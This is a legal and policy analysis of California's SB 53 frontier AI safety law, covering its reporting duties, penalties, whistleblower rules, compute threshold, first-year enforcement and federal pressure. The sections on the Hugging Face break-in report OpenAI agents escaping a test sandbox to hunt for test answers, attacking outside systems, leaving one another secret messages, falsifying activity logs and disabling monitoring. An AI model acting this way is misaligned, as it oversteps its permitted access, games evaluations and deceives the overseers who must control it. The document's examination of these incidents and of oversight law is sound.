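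The public cannot obtain either kind of document, because section 22757.13(f) exempts both from California's public records law. OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. OES must also produce a yearly report of anonymized, combined details, starting January 1, 2027. The act is weakest on what happens after a company files a report. LawAI notes that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, even after reading that its model is dangerous.

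### False statements and penalties

Section 22757.12(e) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk their frontier models pose or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents that SB 53 requires, so a blog post or an executive's interview could violate it. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt.

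Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies when a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

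The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under it. Section 5(c) of the act preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general might be able to use California's general ban on unlawful business practices.

The legislature also left "violation" undefined. If a company publishes its framework 100 days late, a court could treat that as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as one for each day, with a maximum of $100 million. Only the second reading would do much to deter a company with billions in revenue.

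### Whistleblowers

The Labor Code provisions apply to every frontier developer and protect "covered employees," whom section 1107(b) defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Under section 1107.1(a), a developer may not punish these employees for reporting a danger or violation, or forbid such reports by contract or policy. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

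The company must inform covered employees of these rights through a permanent workplace notice or in writing once a year. Large frontier developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. They must update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and share the reports and responses every quarter with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

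An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the protected report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If the employee wins, the court may also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

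The act's whistleblower provisions have their own definitions, which are broader in two ways. They refer to foundation models rather than frontier models, so a covered employee can report a danger from one of the company's less powerful models. They also count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only loss of property. The developer does not have to report such a theft to OES, but employees whose job is to prevent one may have whistleblower protection.

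Critics think the whistleblower protection covers too few people. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) blamed late amendments for narrowing it. The definition of a covered employee is also unclear. LawAI explains that a court could read it to include anyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. Either reading excludes contractors unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees.

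An older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, addresses much of this criticism. It protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to a government agency or to a suitable person at work, and section 1107.1(j) of SB 53 leaves that right intact. Since SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework, breaking a promise in the framework violates the law. An engineer who has nothing to do with safety would therefore be protected for reporting that the company skipped a test its framework required.

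Suppose instead that the company ran every test it had promised, but the same engineer believes the tests were too weak to reveal a serious danger. The company has broken no law, so the engineer is protected only if they are a covered employee. The older law also helps less at smaller frontier developers, which have no compulsory framework to violate. It is therefore reasonable to call the protection an "illusion" for contractors, but the word is too strong for the protection as a whole.

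Covered employees must judge whether a danger could affect more than 50 people, and LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would seemingly not qualify. New York's existing whistleblower law covers a danger of significant harm to one person. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who used the channel properly could therefore be identified and still lose in court. The act also does not expressly protect an employee who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

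The penalties for retaliation are small. The $1 million maximum does not apply, and the Labor Code fine is at most $10,000 per violation. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts long disputes over what a court can award. LawAI, however, believes an employee who sued would be entitled to damages. The act supports this view by making its own remedies additional to those in other state laws, but it does not mention damages, so a company could dispute this.

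*More on SB 53*, a Substack post, makes the opposite criticism, arguing that California's general whistleblower laws were already significant and that the additions have "serious side-effects." But the general laws covered only reports of illegal conduct, a gap that Newsom's working group had pointed out. SB 53 fills that gap for safety staff and could simply be extended to every employee and contractor.

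### CalCompute

Section 11546.8 of the Government Code creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for research that benefits the public. The section imposes no duties on companies. The consortium is to have 14 unpaid members: four representing universities, other research institutions and national laboratories; three representing labor organizations; three representing groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists; and four technical experts.

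The consortium's report, due by January 1, 2027, must cover the cost of building and running the cluster, possible sources of funding, and rules for deciding who may use it. The legislature wanted the cluster to be part of the University of California if possible, in which case the university could accept private donations for it. None of this, including the consortium itself, takes effect until the legislature funds it in the state budget.

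### The clauses on federal law

Several provisions of SB 53 accommodate federal rules. The most detailed, section 22757.13(h) to (j), lets OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require any report to California.

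A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to OES. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting the state one, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. If OES designated a voluntary federal guidance document, a developer that chose to use it would become legally bound by it, and California could enforce it even though the federal government could not. If the federal standard later became too weak, OES would have to withdraw the designation.

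The substitution applies only to section 22757.13, which covers incident reports. Companies would still have to produce frameworks and transparency reports under section 22757.12, however thorough a federal disclosure rule was, unless that rule preempted those duties.

Under Section 5(d), the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government entity. If the Defense Department bought a specially built model under a contract that prohibited the company from disclosing anything about it, the company would not have to publish a transparency report for that model. It would still have to publish reports for the models it sold to everyone else. The word "strictly" suggests that the exemption applies only when a company cannot obey both the contract and the act.

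Section 5(e), the clause that yields to federal preemption, adds little to what the Constitution already provides. Section 5(f) preempts local rules by barring California's cities and counties from enforcing any adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The legislature evidently thought that one set of rules was better than many within California.

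Federal definitions could also affect who is covered. The Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions each year, and section 22757.14(b) requires it to align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, to the extent consistent with the act's purposes.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company had revenue of $600 million last year, including its affiliates, and has never trained a frontier model. It trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25:

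8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The total is 10 percent above the threshold, while the original was 20 percent below it, so only the fine-tuned model is a frontier model. The company would need a transparency report to release the fine-tuned version, but not to release the original on its own.

The company may have become a frontier developer much earlier. If it planned all the fine-tuning from the beginning, it became one when it started the first training run, because it already intended to use more than 10^26 operations. If it thought of the fine-tuning only afterward, it became one when it began that work intending to pass the threshold.

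With $600 million in revenue, it is a large frontier developer and owes every duty. With $400 million, it is a frontier developer only.

| Duty or consequence | Section | Revenue of $600 million | Revenue of $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | 22757.12(a), (b) | Yes | No |
| Publish basic facts at each release | 22757.12(c)(1) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments at each release | 22757.12(c)(2) | Yes | No |
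| Send OES summaries of risk from internal use | 22757.12(d) | Yes | No |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | 22757.12(e)(1)(A) | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about following the framework | 22757.12(e)(1)(B) | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 22757.13(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Protect covered employees and tell them their rights | Labor Code 1107.1(a)–(d) | Yes | Yes |
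| Provide an anonymous internal channel | Labor Code 1107.1(e) | Yes | No |
| Risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | 22757.15 | Yes | No |

The trade associations objected to a revenue test because the same model is equally dangerous whether a larger or smaller company develops it. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would owe the heavier duties if other companies in its group earned another $150 million, because the combined $550 million would make it a large frontier developer.

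### The threshold problem

With a more efficient training method, the company in the example might have needed only 9 × 10^25 operations to train an equally capable model. It would then have no obligations under SB 53, whether its revenue was $600 million or $60 billion.

Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic, one of the leading companies. In December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which says that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier of what AI can do, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also quotes the remark that "in many cases they used considerably less," and reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.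 SB 53 counts reinforcement learning too, so these models remain below its threshold.

SB 53 could still apply to Anthropic, because Kaplan's statement covers only most of its models. A reply to backslashN suggests that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the act's computing threshold. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue would make it a large one. But the duties to publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report incidents apply only to frontier models. Anthropic could release a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing its risk assessments, even if that model was more capable than a rival's frontier model. It may publish them anyway, but the purpose of SB 53 was to stop relying on companies' goodwill.

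Lawyers and researchers had foreseen that the threshold might work less well over time, though they disagreed about how. The law firm Orrick, in its briefing *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected more models to cross the threshold as computing improved and investment grew, which could subject more developers to the law than the legislature intended. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected other major laboratories to cross it soon, but also warned that more efficient methods could produce riskier models below it. Its example was DeepSeek, whose latest models fell below the threshold although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both trends can occur at once, but Kaplan's figures show that riskier models below the threshold are already a serious problem for the law.

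Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited scope but argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps the definition of "frontier" up to date. The legislature's main way of doing so is the yearly review under section 22757.14. The legislature also wrote in the act's findings that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

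The review is a slow remedy because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. The department's first report is due on January 1, 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, shows none filed so far. A bill passed later in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. On June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's figures appeared, the department also stopped accepting public comments for its first review, although it must still consider recent evidence.

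Choosing a replacement for the threshold is harder. The Department must favor a simple test that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. Computing power is simple and can be assessed before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training had typically been too high. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more of the Claude models, but also weaker models from other companies, and more efficient training would eventually let capable models fall below that threshold too.

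Kaplan's article is about a different measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies use it, among other measurements, to limit how fast they advance. Neither proposed it for SB 53, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It would suit the act poorly because a company can forecast a model's loss but can't be sure of it before training, and outsiders would need the company's data to check it. Pretraining loss also misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science and programming.

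In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended going beyond SB 53 by setting baseline safety standards for all AI companies and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Rules for all companies would make the threshold less important, but they would also end the narrow scope that Reason Foundation values and that spares small developers.

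A smaller fix would follow the act's whistleblower provisions and apply the other duties to every foundation model that a frontier developer trains. Anthropic would then have to report on its smaller Claude models if it had trained at least one model above the threshold. A company that had never trained a model above the threshold would still have none of these duties, however capable its models were.

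## How SB 53 worked in its first year

SB 53 made companies' published safety plans legally binding on January 1, 2026, but no case enforcing them under the act became public that year. The state considered the year's best-known AI safety incident to be outside the act's reporting rules, and California's attorney general eventually went to court over it under much older laws.

### The published frameworks and the first complaint

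Most large developers had safety frameworks before the act took effect, so the act mainly changed the legal status of those documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies models by how dangerous their abilities are and sets out safeguards for the riskier levels.

SB 53 allows companies to weaken their frameworks if they publish the change and explain it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly grades nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

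The first public accusation under SB 53 came in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models in that category, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

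OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy," the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

Both parts of this defense have weaknesses. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the documents and said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI could have amended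 the framework before the release. The act excuses statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, which might protect OpenAI's claims about its compliance, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public case over the model appears to have followed, so it remains unclear how strictly a court would read a framework. Outsiders did use OpenAI's published promises against it, as the legislature had intended, but the company had published its framework and safety reports before any law required them. SB 53 added the possibility of a penalty. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the law was easy to comply with, since a company need only choose a plan, keep to it and be honest about it.

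### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a popular platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into its systems without any human telling them to.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, but the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The models were acting as agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with another research group, Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had found a message board and used it to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reported.

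The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models were responsible. The attack reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Reuters then linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

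### Why OES said OpenAI did not have to report it

On August 10, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in resembled each of them to some degree.

One kind of critical safety incident under SB 53 is tampering with, stealing or gaining unauthorized access to a model's weights in a way that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

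Another is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack fit the legislature's description of such a risk unusually well, because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But access to five datasets fell far short of the act's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage.

Loss of control over a model also counts, but again only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI plainly lost control.

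OES's conclusion is harder to defend for the remaining kind, deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the behavior demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The investigators found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. KQED reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That may be too generous to the company, because the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception, and this test, which did not involve forging logs, was designed to measure hacking skill.

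If the exclusion does not apply, the outcome depends on whether the deception "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase that no court has interpreted. There is a fair case that it did, because hundreds of agents were able to hack outside companies and hide evidence from their developer. OpenAI could answer that the agents were looking for test answers and did limited damage.

Snow may not have had the evidence to consider this point, since METR and Redwood published their findings only in late August. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An exclusion for tests would not help OpenAI if this happened during ordinary work. The company may have reported either episode to OES since then,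 but the public would not know, because incident reports are confidential.

### The argument over the gap

OES defended the outcome in a statement to Mission Local, saying that the legislature had not meant companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That reasoning is sensible for an ordinary hack of an AI company, but weak when the company's own models do the hacking.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that when the act passed, it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for an incident report. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act. The legislature had dropped annual audits from the bill, so the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate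 as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. He has since called the gap in incident reporting a mistake. He also told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. This is plausible, because SB 1047 would have made some incidents reportable when a model's unrequested behavior raised the risk of disaster, even if no one had been injured. It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, since a duty to report is not a safeguard.

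Newsom's office took the criticism as an attack on the veto. Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson, replied that the governor had signed SB 53 and that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." But the act's yearly review concerns which models and developers the act covers, not which incidents developers must report. The legislature can amend the incident definition at any time, as it can any law. Newsom had been more candid in 2025, when he said that the act "does a little, not enough," a remark that ARI quoted.

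The outside investigation also had gaps. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides almost no evidence of whether OpenAI behaved responsibly. SB 53 would not have supplied that evidence even if the attack had been reportable. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws require incident reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. A one-page description from the developer is a weak substitute for the original records when agents can falsify their own logs.

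Other states also turned to general law. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports that 15 states demanded answers from the company. In their August 4 letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the attorneys general cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous evaluations. They wrote that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law.

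### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act it had lobbied against a year earlier. In a LinkedIn post, the company called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety," according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to better protect the whole development process against models that get around internal security.

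OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face fits that definition. The definition might not cover an attack on OpenAI's own systems, or an agent that escaped its sandbox and only posted something on a public website. California would learn more than it does now, but it could still miss early warnings from incidents with no outside victim.

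The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks on August 3, eighteen days before OpenAI's post. Calvin welcomed OpenAI's request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, but he found the company's claim to support SB 53 "a little funny." Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained that companies could not condemn a reckless race while fighting sensible rules.

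Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could become a "moat" around established companies, since smaller rivals would have to spend heavily on staff and monitoring. He thought the protections might still be necessary. Startups would be exempt if the legislature applied the monitoring duty only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as it did with the framework duty. If it applied the duty to every frontier developer, Kimura's objection would be much stronger.

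OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have passed.

### The audit laws and Newsom's order

California has enacted two laws on AI audits, but neither requires developers to have one. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes both. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. If an AI company is later sued over harm, having had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability, so the audit may help its defense but doesn't give it immunity. The criteria for approving auditors are due by May 1, 2027.

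AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, will from 2029 require people and firms that audit AI systems to register and to meet standards for independence and reporting, but it does not guarantee them any clients.

On September 18, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. He told state agencies to speed up the two audit laws and to recommend, by November 16, what to do about mandatory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, emergency shutdown switches and wider incident reporting. The version of SB 1047 that he vetoed had included both verification and shutdown. The baseline standards and independent testing that his administration recommended in November would be much heavier regulation than SB 53.

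The usefulness of independent testing is limited by how much access and independence evaluators have. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of such testing. One example is the restrictions that METR and Redwood accepted. Evaluators who need a company's permission for access will find it hard to refuse the company's terms, and a legal right of access would improve their position.

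The recommendations have no force until the legislature acts on them, and most new California laws take effect the following January. Moses notes that an urgency clause would avoid the wait but needs a two-thirds vote. The decision will also fall to a new governor, Xavier Becerra, because Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

### Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, subpoenaed the company on September 30, and sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls.

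The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the Hugging Face attack as the foreseeable result of OpenAI testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. He also alleges that the company misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and constant monitoring.

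According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. Bonta says the company "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and by answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta had escapes too, which gives some support to his point about other laboratories but does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI's own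 assurances were false.

Bonta brought the case under laws other than SB 53. The complaint's caption names the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a plaintiff can prove an "unlawful" practice by showing a breach of another statute. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" would fit that approach if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. But the complaint's opening allegations do not invoke SB 53, and neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions it as a basis for the suit.

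The choice probably reflects what each law lets him ask for. SB 53 offers a civil penalty, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The fines themselves may be modest. The complaint seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation apiece, the total for two defendants would be:

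80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A single violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. A court could count violations of the Unfair Competition Law differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements or people misled, and impose a far larger total penalty.

Days earlier, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, had sued five AI developers under the same law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of building systems that the companies cannot control. Their examples go well beyond Hugging Face and include unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups could not have sued for SB 53's penalties because only the attorney general can seek them.

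### What California still has to settle

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a long guide by Ziosi and others to putting SB 53 into practice. They defend the act as a response to an evidence problem. A state that regulates too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law produces evidence that lawmakers can use later. They also call the act a first step and want California to get enough information about serious incidents.

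Some of the choices left to California concern matters that caused trouble in 2026. The state has to decide which companies the act should cover, which is now harder because some leading models use less computing than the threshold. It also has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether one safeguard depended on one condition, and a more precise framework would have settled that in advance. However, the act gives officials no power to approve or reject a framework, so California may only be able to request more detail.

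The third choice is how to sort urgent incident reports from the rest, which will matter more if the legislature widens the definition of an incident. A rule that covered every loss of control would have brought in more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone, many of them perhaps trivial, a problem Newsom's expert group had warned of. One compromise would require developers to report promptly whenever a model gets into an outside organization's systems without permission, and to submit a periodic summary of the escapes they contained.

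SB 53 lets OES receive documents but gives it no clear power to inspect a laboratory or order a test. Ziosi and others write that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check what companies say, which describes the aim better than the statute. Their report calls for a stronger system of evaluation and identifies recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would take over the work of developing better AI, as a problem California has yet to address.

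The report discloses that several contributors have since taken jobs with organizations that have a direct interest in the act: Michael Chen at OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, at OpenAI. These moves are a reason to read its recommendations with some care, though few people know the subject well enough to write such a guide, and the companies and the state are competing to hire them.

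### Burden and benefit after a year

The evidence from 2026 suggests that SB 53 places little burden on large developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex based on its own interpretation of its framework, and no known penalty followed. The act did not require any company to delay a model. Reason Foundation considers this restraint a strength because companies can experiment while disclosure gives policymakers better information. OpenAI's request for a stricter law also makes it hard to argue that the existing one is a severe burden, at least for a company of its size.

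The large costs OpenAI reported that year came from its response to the break-in. In its August post, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said better security for testing and training came at "great cost and delays to frontier research." It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, The Next Web reported. SB 53 required none of these measures. The new duties that OpenAI proposed would make some of them compulsory, so the act's light burden in 2026 does not show how heavy the burden of a strengthened version would be. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties but also fewer lawyers, and there is little public evidence about how the act affected them.

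The benefit is harder to find. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack from the victim and then from OpenAI, and about the 80 losses of control from a subpoena and a lawsuit. Even a reportable incident would have gone to OES in confidence. The act did give the Midas Project a legal obligation to cite, and it may have made companies more careful in ways outsiders can't observe. OES may also have learned something useful from the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. A court weighing the act under the dormant commerce clause would compare its burden on interstate trade with its benefit to Californians, and so far the state can document the small burden much better than the benefit.

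OES's first yearly report is due on January 1, 2027, and should provide some of the missing evidence. If it shows no incident reports, even though OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times, the legislature will have a strong reason to rewrite the definition of an incident.

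## The December 2025 order and its treatment of SB 53

Three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump told federal agencies to find and challenge the state AI laws that his administration considered onerous. The December order is just under 1,400 words by Bullock's count, and most of it assigns tasks to particular officials. Trump does not mention SB 53 in the order, so the danger to the act depends on how those officials interpret their instructions and whether they carry them out.

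### What the order directs

In section 1 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, Trump makes three complaints about state AI laws. He says that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups," that some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states regulate beyond their own borders. He believes Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination is an example of the second problem. The complaint about bias does not apply to SB 53, which does not regulate models' answers. The one about startups hardly applies either, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the act's main duties. The complaint about borders fits SB 53 better. A developer normally sells the same model everywhere, so a safety framework written to satisfy California affects how the company works in every state.

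Section 2, a single sentence, commits the United States to maintaining its "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI." Later sections target state laws that conflict with this policy. Trump does not define "onerous" or "minimally burdensome." The administration evidently did not mean to condemn every state law, since section 4 allows the Commerce Department to praise those that promote innovation, but read literally, any state law might conflict with a national framework simply because it isn't national. An official could call SB 53 minimally burdensome because companies write their own safety plans, or onerous because they must answer to one more government.

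Section 3 calls for an AI Litigation Task Force to be set up within 30 days. It is to consult four White House advisers, including the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (David Sacks when Trump signed the order), about which laws to challenge. The task force may sue over laws on the Commerce list, but it doesn't have to wait for the list or limit itself to it, so the Justice Department could sue California over SB 53 at any time.

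Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish that list. It must at least include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. SB 53 is most likely to be listed under the second category, since most of its duties are to publish or report something. Commerce would have to argue that the act may compel disclosure unconstitutionally, or else call it onerous on more general grounds. The department must also say which laws it is referring to the Task Force, so it could list SB 53 without recommending a lawsuit.

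Being on the list has no legal effect on a state law by itself, but it exposes the state to the funding threats in section 5. Within the same 90 days, Commerce was to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the broadband money left for purposes other than building networks. Section 5(b), which has no deadline, requires every agency to consider whether it can limit other federal grants to states that have no offending AI law or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant lasts. A Task Force lawsuit against a state's law would put these grants at risk even if Commerce never listed the law. If California signed such an agreement for SB 53, Attorney General Rob Bonta could not seek penalties during the grant period. Employees could probably still sue over retaliation, because they can bring their own cases.

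Section 6 gives the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) 90 days after Commerce publishes its list to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard. If Commerce had published on time, the deadline would have been June 9, 2026. The commission could decide against a standard. If it adopted one that survived in court, companies would still have to disclose some information, whereas a successful lawsuit against SB 53 would remove the act's requirements without replacing them.

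Section 7 is much less of a threat to SB 53 because it concerns state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs, and SB 53 contains no such requirement. The section gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to issue a statement on those laws.

Under Section 8, two White House advisers are to draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal framework that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The section sets no deadline. Such a framework could preempt SB 53, but only if Congress enacted it, which Bullock considered unlikely.

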